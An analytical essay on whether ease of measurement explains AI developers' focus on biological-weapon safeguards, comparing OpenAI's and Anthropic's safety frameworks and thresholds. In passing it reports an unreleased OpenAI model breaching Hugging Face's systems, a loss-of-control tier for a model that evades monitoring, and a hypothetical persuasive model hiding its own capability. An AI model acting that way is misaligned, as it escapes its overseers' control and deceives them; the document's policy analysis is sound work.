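# Does ease of measurement explain why AI developers' misuse safeguards concentrate on biological weapons?

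## The streetlight effect and the claim about biological safeguards

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions on almost any subject, and some answers could help a person make a biological weapon, break into computer systems or run a campaign of political deception. The companies that build the most capable models try to limit such misuse by training the models to refuse some requests, filtering others and monitoring accounts for signs of abuse.

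The leading developers have mostly kept their firmest commitments and strictest filters for biological weapons. They usually explain this by the stakes, since an engineered virus could spread far beyond its first victims. A less flattering explanation is that developers have focused on biology because its tests are cheap to run and easy to report. This explanation applies the streetlight effect, an old idea about research, to AI safety.

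### The drunkard's search

The streetlight effect is the habit of searching where it is easiest to look instead of where the thing is most likely to be. The name comes from a joke in which a policeman helps a drunk man look for his keys under a streetlight. When the policeman asks whether he is sure he dropped them there, the man says he lost them in the park but is looking under the streetlight because the light is there. The joke was in print by the 1920s. A post on a linguists' mailing list, *Joke*, reprints a 1932 version from the magazine *Boys' Life*, in which a sober Mr. Snoop looks for a five-dollar bill a block away from where he lost it.

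The philosopher Abraham Kaplan introduced the story to social science methodology in 1964 as "the principle of the drunkard's search". *Big Data's Streetlight Effect*, an ethnographer's article in The New Republic, uses it to criticize the enthusiasm for large computerized datasets and defines the effect as researchers' tendency to study what is easy to study.

Economists have since tried to measure the effect. In *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024) studied the search for genes that treatments might target. Researchers first collected data on human genes that overlap with those of laboratory mice, because these are cheaper to study. Diseases for which early data had turned up a promising gene were 16 percentage points less likely to yield a breakthrough than diseases for which early efforts had failed. An early find apparently kept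 researchers working on genes they already had data on, while failure led them to explore others. Competition weakened the effect but didn't remove it.

Searching under the lamp is a sensible way to start, though, if the keys could be anywhere. Noam Chomsky used the same joke to describe how science works and added that science "has no other choice". The search becomes biased only when the lit area gets more effort than the chance and value of finding something there justify. So anyone who accuses AI developers of this bias needs some idea, independent of the tests, of where the harm lies.

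The streetlight effect is often confused with two related ideas. The first is Goodhart's law. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A developer would run into this problem if it trained its model to refuse the exact questions on a published biology test. The model's score would drop, but a patient user might still get the same help by rewording the questions.

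The McNamara fallacy concerns what people come to believe about things they cannot count. Daniel Yankelovich named it in 1971 after Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary who tracked the Vietnam War through figures such as enemy dead. Yankelovich described how people measure what is easy, then disregard the rest, then presume that the rest is unimportant, and finally deny that it exists. The drunk has not gone that far, because he knows his keys are in the park. Similarly, a developer could believe that AI-written propaganda is dangerous and still assign its staff to biology because they know how to test for biological risks. It would commit McNamara's error if it then concluded that propaganda is harmless because nobody has measured the danger. In practice, one error may lead to the other.

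### Five terms

*Uplift* is how much better a person does at a task with an AI model than with the tools otherwise available, such as the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a trial in which 153 novices were split into two groups, one with language models and one with only the internet, to carry out tasks in a laboratory. In the language-model group, 5.2% completed the full sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. This difference is well within chance, so the trial detected no uplift on that measure.

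A *proxy* is a quantity that researchers measure because they cannot measure the harm itself. Researchers cannot stage a biological attack to test whether a chatbot helps, so they need a substitute. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes one, in which volunteers wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon and biodefense experts graded them. Anthropic calls such trials "imperfect proxies".

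A *capability threshold* is a level of model ability, set in advance, at which a developer says stronger protection is needed. Anthropic has one for models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*).

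A *safeguard* is anything that makes misuse harder. For example, Anthropic uses classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests and answers for a narrow class of dangerous information and block it.

A *safety framework* is the published policy that ties thresholds to safeguards. OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. According to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a "High" level of biological or chemical capability triggers security controls and, if OpenAI releases the model to outsiders, safeguards against misuse.

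### The claim as a chain

Put together, these terms give the streetlight explanation a definite form, a chain with four links:

1. A domain of misuse has a cheap proxy.
2. The proxy yields a number that a company can report.
3. The number supports a capability threshold.
4. Crossing the threshold triggers safeguards.

A domain without an easily measured proxy is left out from the start, however much harm its misuse could cause. Any protection it gets depends on someone's judgment in each case.

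Biology fits the chain fairly well. Once experts have written a set of questions, a computer can score every new model on it, and the developer can publish the score in its release report. The later links were visible when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Rising scores meant that the company could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with basic scientific training, so it applied stricter protections as a precaution. Under Anthropic's policy, losing that assurance of safety was enough, even though the scores had not shown that the model was dangerous. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* comes closer still to writing the chain into policy, since it lists "measurable" among the criteria for a risk that the company tracks.

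None of this requires the proxy to be good. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that a model's score on a standard set of questions predicts its score on similar questions, but predicting its performance on real tasks requires assuming that the test tasks resemble them. It also doesn't require developers to report the score in a form that outsiders can interpret. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked developers' reports against a reporting standard of 23 criteria. OpenAI's report on its o3 model met, at least in part, 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to a test on laboratory protocols, and 8 of the 22 that applied to a set of long-form questions on biological risk.

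The first problem with this chain is that the severity of biological threats may explain both the tests and the safeguards. If people fund virology tests because they fear pandemics, and developers adopt safeguards for the same reason, biology will have both the best tests and the strictest safeguards. Anthropic describes its own history in roughly this way, saying that its assessment of the potential consequences made biological weapons a major initial focus of its evaluations and safety measures. A company's account of its own motives is not strong evidence, but it is enough to show that a correlation between tests and safeguards cannot establish that ease of measurement caused the safeguards.

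Biology may also not be the easier domain to measure. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization that writes tests for AI models, argues in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* that biological risk is harder to observe, measure and understand than cyber risk. A model can find a software flaw, write the code to exploit it and act directly inside digital systems, whereas a would-be bioterrorist still has to acquire materials and get experiments to work. If SecureBio is right, the streetlight explanation holds only in a narrower form: tests can easily approximate models' biological knowledge, but the harm that might follow is hard to measure. SecureBio's own work fits this version, since it combines several biology tests into a single index and tracks it over time. But hacking ability is also easy to test, so anyone who favors the streetlight explanation has to identify which later step in it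 holds for biology but fails for hacking.

### Who has made the argument

The published statement closest to this claim is in Sørensen (2026), *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks*, a response to a Danish government assessment of biological threats. The assessment found that AI gives limited help to people without professional training and significant help to competent ones. Sørensen argues that developers nevertheless build their guardrails against the novice because the novice is "the thing you can score." An evaluator can give an untrained person a model and compare the result with what that person could have found through ordinary web searches. A trained scientist, by contrast, asks ordinary questions about protein structure or purification that don't reveal their purpose. Sørensen does not deny that novices could get dangerous help, but argues that ease of measurement is a poor reason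 to design safeguards around them.

Others have made the same point about testing. Wiblin (2026) interviewed Richard Moulange, a biosecurity specialist at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, and the published summary says that novices dominate evaluations partly because undergraduates are "cheap and plentiful test subjects". Moulange himself puts it more mildly, saying he is glad that researchers can measure uplift to novices but does not want this to displace measuring it in experts. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a statistical reason for using novices. They are roughly interchangeable, so an experimenter can assign them to groups at random and expect the groups to match. Experts vary more, since they include both a postdoc with three years of cell culture and a professor with twenty years of virology.

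A reader of that essay defended the focus on novices on grounds other than convenience. If one person in a million would kill millions given the chance, the expected number of such people is 300 among 300 million Americans but 0.2 among 200,000 biology PhDs. The essay's author replied that experts benefit from a model earlier, so testing them gives earlier warning. Both points seem partly right, and together they show how hard it is to prove that someone chose a focus because it was easy to measure when there are other good reasons for it.

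Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, say the field fixates on a "lone wolf virus terrorist", and that some companies publish tests on pandemics without detailing whether the same models could aid a chemical or explosive attack. But they attribute the companies' attention to such weapons to genuine concern and fear of legal liability, and do not blame ease of testing. *The Field of AI Alignment* uses the word "streetlighting", but to criticize research on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend.

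None of these writers compares biology as a whole with hacking and persuasion. The broader claim extends Sørensen's argument from the choice of whom to test within biology to the choice of biology over other kinds of misuse. Evidence for the narrower argument does not necessarily support the broader claim.

### Seeing the concentration

Outsiders have to infer how a company divides its attention from what it publishes, and the most visible sign is the set of risk thresholds in its safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that Microsoft's framework covers weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy, and that it needs a stronger justification for leaving out persuasion. By this measure, persuasion looks neglected, while hacking and biology appear to get equal attention. But a mention is weak evidence of how much attention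 a risk gets, since Anthropic found some reference to biological risk in every framework that frontier developers had published by July 2025.

Dedicated filters differ more sharply between domains. In September 2025 Anthropic was applying its classifiers only to the Claude Opus 4 family, under protections aimed narrowly at weapons of mass destruction. The industry's association, the Frontier Model Forum, has published a catalog of defenses specific to biology, the *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025). The pattern had shifted by 2026, when Anthropic gave selected companies and government agencies early access to its Claude Mythos model, ahead of broader deployment, so that they could strengthen their defenses against its hacking ability. OODA Loop's *‘All it will take is one screw-up’*, a brief on a news report from the same year, describes AI executives who see biology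 as the next field to secure *after* cybersecurity. An explanation needs to account for this shift as well as the 2025 pattern.

Published tests are the remaining sign, and a weak one, because developers choose what to publish.

Spending would be better evidence of effort than thresholds, filters and tests. Anthropic writes that it invests "considerable resources" in studying AI and cybersecurity but gives no amounts, and it is not clear that any developer publishes a breakdown by type of misuse. The other measures therefore have to serve as proxies, and they can mislead. A company might spend heavily on catching fraud and influence operations through account monitoring, which shows up little in a framework, and so appear to focus only on biological weapons.

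### Rival explanations and three predictions

Four other explanations compete with the streetlight effect:

- **Severity:** a pandemic could kill more people than other kinds of misuse, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that almost every AI leader it asks in private names a killer pathogen as the greatest worry.
- **Irreversibility:** a pathogen copies itself, so nobody can recall it after release.
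- **Tractable defense:** a filter can block a small set of specialized topics at little cost to most users.
- **Outside demand:** governments asked for attention to biology, and Peppin et al. (2025) list a since-rescinded US executive order, the EU's AI Act and the international summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul.

The most serious rival explanation is severity of harm. Severity and ease of testing both predict that safeguards will concentrate on biology, so evidence from biology alone cannot distinguish between them. The two explanations differ in three other predictions.

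If developers focus on the risks that are easiest to measure, they will demote risks that they consider severe but cannot test. If they focus on the most severe risks instead, those risks will keep their rank, and developers will guard against them with broad precautions that don't depend on test scores, such as limits on who may use a model. The best evidence is a developer's ranking from before the demotion, since a company that drops a risk has an incentive to call it minor afterwards. Microsoft's omission of persuasion is weak evidence by itself, because Microsoft may think persuasion is less harmful.

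The streetlight explanation also predicts that effort will shift when a new measure appears, even if the harm has not changed. Hoelzemann and colleagues could test this using the overlap between human and mouse genes, which made some genes easier to study for reasons unrelated to their medical value. AI has no comparably clean test. A new evaluation often reveals that models are more capable than anyone had thought, and a developer who cared only about severity would react to that too. Stronger evidence for the streetlight explanation would be an evaluation that only confirmed what experts already believed but still led developers to add a threshold or a filter.

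Finally, if ease of measurement explains the focus on biology, developers should keep running tests that are no longer informative. A test stops being informative when it saturates, meaning that models score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them. A developer worried about severity would then pay for a harder, more expensive test, such as a trial in a real laboratory, while a developer drawn by convenience would keep running the old test and citing the result. Continued safeguards are not evidence either way, because the danger may outlast the usefulness of the test.

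## OpenAI's rule that a tracked risk must be measurable

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, labeled a beta, in December 2023. OpenAI (2023) tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity; persuasion; model autonomy (a model's ability to act, spread or improve itself with little human help); and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. It rated models in each category as Low, Medium, High or Critical. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored Medium or lower after safeguards, and would continue developing one only if it scored High or lower.

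OpenAI defined all four risk levels for persuasion by comparing models with human persuaders. It reasoned that strong persuasion is rare because it takes people a lot of effort, as in a one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast, whereas a model could produce anything up to its skill level at almost no cost. A Low model was about as persuasive as a low-quality article, and a Medium model matched typical human writing, such as an op-ed from a reputable news source. A High model was as effective as a "country-wide change agent", enough to affect elections dramatically. A Critical model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests, and OpenAI called this "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states".

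Some of these levels are much easier to test than others. Researchers can show an op-ed to one group and a model's article to another, then compare how far opinions move. An equivalent experiment for a country-wide change agent is hard to imagine. OpenAI set the threshold anyway, and admitted that its levels from Medium upward were speculative in every category. When it explained why it had grouped the risks as it did, it cited testing for the worst case in each area, assigning specialists and tailoring the mitigations, but it did not require that a risk be measurable. The beta even included a process for finding "unknown unknowns", meaning catastrophic risks that nobody had yet identified or learned to test.

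### The five criteria

The requirement arrived sixteen months later, in version 2. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tests for these capabilities whenever it releases a frontier model and prepares safeguards for the point at which a model crosses a threshold. A capability becomes a Tracked Category only if the risk it creates meets all five of these criteria:

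1. *Plausible*: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. *Measurable*: OpenAI can build its own tests, or take over existing ones, for abilities that "closely track" how much severe harm is possible.
3. *Severe*: in some credible scenario, the capability kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
4. *Net new*: people could not already bring about the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with tools from around 2021.
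5. *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm immediately, or no feasible measure can remedy it.

OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that Meta's Frontier AI Framework partly informed these criteria, though it doesn't say which ones.

Under OpenAI's definition, a risk can be "measurable" even if no tests for it exist yet, as long as OpenAI could build them. But the tests must closely track the potential for harm, so OpenAI could not justify a biology quiz merely by pointing out that it is cheap. On paper, then, the rule guards against the streetlight effect. In practice, a lot depends on how closely a test has to track the harm, and the framework gives no standard for that. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), is also less precise than the definition. It describes Tracked Categories as "established areas where we have mature evaluations and ongoing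 safeguards", which makes it sound as though a risk qualifies because good tests for it already exist.

A risk must meet all five criteria to be tracked, so one that could kill millions of people would not qualify if OpenAI could not measure it. It would instead become a Research Category, a class that version 2 introduced for capabilities that might contribute to severe harm but do not meet the criteria. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests for these capabilities and to share summaries of its findings where feasible, but it does not set High or Critical thresholds for them. OpenAI's rules therefore demote severe risks that nobody can test, as the streetlight explanation predicts.

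But OpenAI does not seem to apply the rule very strictly. A model reaches the High level of AI self-improvement when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. This effect is much harder to measure than the share of virology questions a model answers correctly. OpenAI tracks self-improvement anyway because, it says, a rapid, hard-to-track acceleration of AI research could have severe, unpredictable consequences.

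### From a test score to a biological threshold

The biological thresholds describe what a model would enable people to do, and neither sets a score. A model reaches High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. A model reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to agents in the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's most dangerous class. It also reaches Critical if it can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human help once connected to laboratory equipment.

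OpenAI must apply security controls and misuse safeguards at the High threshold, and halt further development at the Critical threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the sections on safeguards for giving little detail on how much assurance the safeguards must provide, which weakens the commitment.

Neither of these two thresholds covers models that help existing experts create a *known* threat. The 2023 beta covered them at its Medium level, but version 2 dropped the Low and Medium levels in every category because, according to OpenAI, they had played no operational role. Experts now appear only at Critical, where the threat has to be new. This fits Sørensen's complaint that developers build their guardrails against novices. But the beta also gave a reason, unrelated to scoring, to worry less about experts: they already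 know a lot and have reputations to lose.

OpenAI uses two forms of evidence to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. *Scalable evaluations* are automated tests that measure proxies. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score OpenAI sets in advance as a sign that the model may have crossed the actual threshold. *Deep dives* are slower and more expensive, and include expert attempts to extract dangerous help, studies in real laboratories and assessments by outside evaluators. Every model the framework covers goes through the scalable evaluations. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a deep dive. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

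The automated tests therefore come first, and if a model scores low, the group may recommend no further action. OpenAI relies on these tests because it now improves models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and a laboratory study for every release would be impractical. It describes deep dives as a check that the automated tests measure the right things. This is sensible as long as deep dives happen often enough, but the framework leaves that to the group's discretion.

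OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how the company chooses an indicative threshold. For one test, PhD scientists wrote out 52 laboratory procedures they had used themselves, then wrote questions about what had gone wrong when somebody made a mistake. Twelve other experts took the test, and OpenAI set the threshold at the 80th-percentile expert's score, 36.4%. Astra scored 48.44%. The threshold is clearly tied to human skill, but answering questions about failed procedures does not establish that a model could enable a novice to make a weapon.

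OpenAI has found it harder to translate the Critical threshold into a score. In one test, Astra had to predict how mutations change the activity of SHP2, a well-studied human protein. OpenAI treats this task, which is not dangerous in itself, as a proxy for the ability to design more harmful biological agents. The company wrote that setting an indicative threshold "is difficult" and chose a preliminary value after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. On a scale where 1 means perfect prediction, the threshold was 0.60 and Astra scored 0.40. Biology's place among the Tracked Categories has never been in question, even though probably no one knows how closely such a score tracks the potential for severe harm.

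Severity also affects which tests OpenAI runs. In version 2, OpenAI puts biological and chemical weapons in one category but prioritizes biological tests because it judges biological threats to be potentially more severe. It uses the results as indicators for the whole category.

### Why nuclear risk became a Research Category

Version 2 moved nuclear and radiological threats out of the old CBRN category and into a Research Category of their own. OpenAI explained that basic information about nuclear weapon design is public, but building a working weapon requires extensive, classified expertise, as well as fissile material and specialized equipment. Because of these requirements and the legal controls on information and equipment, OpenAI concluded that nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons "outside a classified context".

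Of all the changes in version 2, this is the clearest case of OpenAI downgrading a severe risk at least partly because the company could not test for it. OpenAI still acknowledged the danger, saying it would prioritize nuclear research because nuclear risks are likely to be substantially more severe, apparently than radiological ones.

The physical barriers complicate this reading. If a chatbot cannot help anyone obtain enriched uranium, it is unlikely to lead to a nuclear attack, however good the tests are. A developer that cared only about expected harm might therefore have made the same decision. Physical barriers exist in biology too, but OpenAI wrote in 2023 that the material requirements for biological and chemical threats are less onerous than for nuclear ones. OpenAI has not said which of the five criteria nuclear risk fails. The scarcity of fissile material seems to make the risk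 less plausible, while the secrecy seems to make it harder to measure.

OpenAI also kept more protection against nuclear risk than the risk's new status suggests. It still builds safeguards to stop its models from helping with dangerous questions about nuclear weapons, and it tests whether the models refuse. If it finds that a model could meaningfully help someone build a nuclear weapon, it plans to strengthen those safeguards in consultation with the US government. The main loss is that OpenAI no longer has a threshold, set in advance, at which it must act.

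In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a long and mostly critical commentary, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz accepted the demotion. He considers biology by far the biggest of the four CBRN threats. He would mostly have been satisfied if OpenAI had argued that nuclear and radiological weapons are not the main issue, but he noted that it had not. He was surprised that OpenAI and the government had not yet solved the problem of testing with classified information.

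### Why persuasion left the framework

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework altogether instead of making it a Research Category. It said that many of the challenges require society-wide solutions, and that persuasion does "not fit the criteria for inclusion" because the framework covers only risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm.

OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion by other means, including the Model Spec (its published rules for how models should behave), a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations that detect and disrupt influence operations. It also cited its work with C2PA, a group that develops standards for recording where digital content comes from, and its support for legislation on the same subject in Florida and California.

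OpenAI did not say that persuasion is too hard to measure, and the structure of version 2 suggests that this was not the deciding reason for not tracking it. If OpenAI had considered persuasion a severe risk that it could not yet test, its rules would have made persuasion a Research Category, where it could have worked on better tests. OpenAI left persuasion off that list too, which implies that it did not expect persuasion to contribute to severe harm as the framework defines it.

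That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 beta, in which OpenAI ranked persuasion alongside biological weapons and described highly persuasive models as a means of controlling nation-states. Version 2 does not explain why the company later demoted persuasion.

Part of the answer may be OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which counts deaths, grave injuries and dollars. A campaign that swung a national election might cause enormous damage that none of these measures would capture. Measurement could therefore have mattered after all, by limiting what OpenAI counts as severe harm. But a simpler reading is that OpenAI set a high bar because it wanted to concentrate on mass casualties. It says it chose this threshold so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their magnitude.

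Mowshowitz rejected the whole approach, objecting that the framework applies only to "specific named and measurable things that might go wrong" and that OpenAI had dropped the explicit search for unknown unknowns. The only technical reason he could find for excluding persuasion was the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He traced that requirement to Meta and saw its point, since people need less preparation for a harm that they can deal with after it starts. But he argued that persuasion might be impossible to reverse because its victims would no longer want to reverse it. A model at the old Critical level for persuasion could presumably convince its users that it was not at that level.

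For the Research Categories, he proposed that OpenAI define High and Critical thresholds even where it does not know how to test for them. OpenAI would judge each model qualitatively and treat any model it suspected of reaching High as High. It had done something similar for persuasion in the beta. OpenAI's more recent biology tests also make the proposal look feasible. One uses a survey of 14 experts to set a provisional threshold for predictions about a protein, and a survey of political scientists could produce a threshold for propaganda. That threshold would be rough, but OpenAI already accepts rough thresholds in biology.

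*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), an article in Fortune, collected other reactions. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the downgrade a mistake because language models are growing more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was simply pursuing revenue. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, said the decision ignored context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous to children or to people living under authoritarian governments. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might stop prioritizing risks just as their models get close to posing them.

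None of these critics blamed the difficulty of measurement, but an AI safety researcher with no connection to OpenAI cited it in the company's defense. Speaking anonymously, he told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and more amorphous than help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack, so he thought it reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through the terms of service. This is roughly the streetlight explanation, but it comes from an outsider who thought the difficulty of testing was a good reason for the decision, and it is little evidence of OpenAI's own motives.

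### Four risks and three sets of tiers

A year later OpenAI made a similar argument itself. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets new legal requirements, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The new document does not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) said in the announcement is still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

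The document sets a much lower threshold for harm. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Its four categories are cyber offense, CBRN, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation is the regulatory name for persuasion, which was thus back on a list of severe risks. The category's definition includes influence operations and election interference.

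OpenAI wrote three capability tiers for each of the other three categories. The upper two CBRN tiers repeat the High and Critical biological thresholds almost word for word. They mention only biological and chemical threats, and the document repeats the earlier explanation of why nuclear weapons are hard to study. The lowest CBRN tier covers models that offer little more than a search engine or that give experts minor help.

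OpenAI sets no tiers for harmful manipulation. It writes that its approach "remains exploratory" because manipulation is such a new area of systemic risk. The claim of newness is odd, since OpenAI had published four levels of persuasion in December 2023. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three categories but is still early in working out how to assess manipulation. It also believes that monitoring after release may address these risks better than testing before release.

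This is better evidence for the streetlight explanation than anything in version 2, because the explanation predicts that a category without a measure will have no threshold. OpenAI could no longer exclude manipulation by definition, and it said the tiers were missing because it had not yet developed a way to assess the risk.

However, OpenAI also calls its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, apart from the ones that concern self-improvement, and warns that they may change substantially, but it still wrote three of them. The highest describes a model so stealthy that monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out its evasion of human control, which must be among the hardest things to measure in the document. OpenAI is evidently willing to write thresholds for a risk that worries it enough, even when the tests are immature. So the missing tiers for manipulation probably reflect less concern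 as well as a lack of tests.

Monitoring is also more practical against influence operations than against biological weapons. An influence operation usually needs many messages over weeks or months, which gives OpenAI repeated chances to notice the accounts and close them. Somebody seeking help with a pathogen may need only a few good answers, and closing the account afterwards would not undo that help, so testing before release is more valuable in that case. However, relying on monitoring means there is no set level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI would have to delay a model.

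### The rewrite that OpenAI has announced

OpenAI may soon replace version 2 of the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework, most of which Axios dated to 2023. OpenAI had found signs that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and another of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The system card for Astra, published in September, still used the High and Critical thresholds, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version by early December.

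The plans OpenAI has described have little to do with which kinds of misuse it tracks. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says it will extend the framework to bring together monitoring, alignment and security measures across training and deployment. The post does not mention persuasion or the five criteria.

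## Anthropic's firm threshold for biology and looser treatment of cyber and persuasion

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, three months before OpenAI released a beta version of its own. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic (2026) reports that some companies have also built filters for biological weapons that resemble its own. Part of the industry's focus on biology may therefore be imitation, so Anthropic's own reasons matter more.

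Anthropic's policy, unlike OpenAI's, does not require a tracked risk to be measurable. But in May 2025 Anthropic treated weapons, hacking and persuasion very differently, and it explained the difference partly by how well it understood each one.

### Weapons, hacking and persuasion in version 2.2

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). At the time, ASL-2 was the baseline for every Anthropic model. ASL-3 added stronger protection against misuse and against theft of a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. A capability threshold determined when Anthropic had to move a model up a level.

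Anthropic set two thresholds for CBRN weapons. The lower one, CBRN-3, covered significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds. Anthropic defined this by how much more hypothetical attackers could achieve with the model than with the online resources of 2023, assuming they had funding and up to a year but no expertise. Crossing CBRN-3 required ASL-3 safeguards. The higher threshold covered help to state weapons programs, and Anthropic expected it to require ASL-4 safeguards, which the company had not yet defined.

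Anthropic set no threshold for hacking. It put "cyber operations", meaning the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks, on a separate list for "ongoing assessment". The list was for capabilities that could pose serious risks but whose thresholds and safeguards were "not clear at present", and cyber operations was the only entry. Anthropic promised to consult experts, run specialized tests before or after release, and document any notable results. It also said it would consider releasing models with advanced hacking abilities in phases or limiting who could use them.

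Anthropic mentioned persuasion only in a footnote. It recognized that highly persuasive models carried potential risks and was consulting experts, but believed the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood to include in our current commitments".

Anthropic had some protection against the use of its models for hacking and persuasion. The ASL-2 baseline included training models to refuse harmful requests and automatically detecting misuse, and the company's usage policy banned misinformation and fraud. But however skilled a model became at hacking or persuasion, Anthropic would not have been obliged to do more.

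The footnote is weaker evidence for the streetlight explanation than it appears. Anthropic left out persuasion because it did not understand the risk well enough, but the same footnote links to the company's own research on measuring how persuasive its models are. Anthropic had a measure of persuasion but apparently did not know how much persuasive skill would lead to a catastrophe. The explanation fits hacking even less well, because Anthropic planned to test for it and did not complain that the tests were inadequate. In both domains, the chain from proxy to safeguard seems to have broken at its third link, where a measurement is used to set a threshold.

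That link held for biology even though the biological threshold was imprecise. Anthropic admitted that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for CBRN weapons and that the comparison with 2023 was hard to make in practice, but it set the threshold anyway and kept a confidential list of the specific capabilities that worried it. It had also once set a threshold for models that could replicate autonomously, partly to have one in place while it learned more about the threats. It could have set a provisional threshold for hacking for the same reason. Perhaps the earlier experience discouraged it, since Anthropic decided in October 2024 that its original levels of autonomy did not call for ASL-3 safeguards after all.

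Anthropic's stated reasons for treating weapons and hacking differently mostly concern expected harm. A model past CBRN-3 could greatly increase the number of people able to cause mass casualties, and Anthropic saw no clear reason to expect defenses to improve to match. With hacking, it thought defenders might use the same abilities, which could make stronger safeguards unnecessary. Because this argument is about the balance between attack and defense, it would apply however easy or hard hacking was to test.

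### How Anthropic decided to activate ASL-3

Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 under a rule it had adopted in October 2024. Previously, the company had specified in advance which tests would show that a model was dangerous. It dropped this approach because predefined tests could miss new risks or be too conservative, and because its most accurate tests changed often. The new rule required Anthropic to make a positive case that each substantially more capable model was far enough below every threshold.

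To make this case, Anthropic had to map the most likely and most consequential threats, present strong test evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not draw those skills out. It also had to forecast informally whether further training or better prompting would change the results before the next round of tests. If it could not make the case, it had to "act as though" the model had crossed the threshold.

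Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold to be released under ASL-2. But the model had improved on proxy tasks for biological weapons, and Anthropic expected later models to come near the threshold soon. After that release, the company decided to put stronger safeguards on its next most advanced model whether or not that model turned out to need them. It wanted to have the safeguards ready before they became mandatory and to start finding their faults early.

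That model was Claude Opus 4, which did clearly better than its predecessor on some CBRN proxy tasks, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some of the outside experts who probed it for dangerous behavior said it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model needed ASL-3 safeguards, so it activated them. It also carried out the follow-up assessment its policy required and concluded that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4.

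Anthropic never found that Opus 4 had crossed CBRN-3. It said that it was still evaluating whether the model had done so and might return it to ASL-2 if it had not. It also warned that assessing a model takes longer as the model approaches a threshold. A footnote in version 2.2 of the policy had already described a possibly "substantial period" in which models are not demonstrably close to a threshold but Anthropic still cannot rule out the risk.

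Claude Sonnet 4 also improved on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but by less. Anthropic judged that Sonnet 4 did not approach the ASL-3 threshold, and did not put its new filters on the model. The difference in test results therefore helped determine which model got the safeguards.

The test scores influenced when Anthropic turned on its safeguards and for which model, but they do not explain why it had built safeguards against these weapons in the first place. Anthropic had published plans for ASL-3 safeguards aimed particularly at CBRN misuse in October 2024, seven months before Opus 4 gave it a reason to use them.

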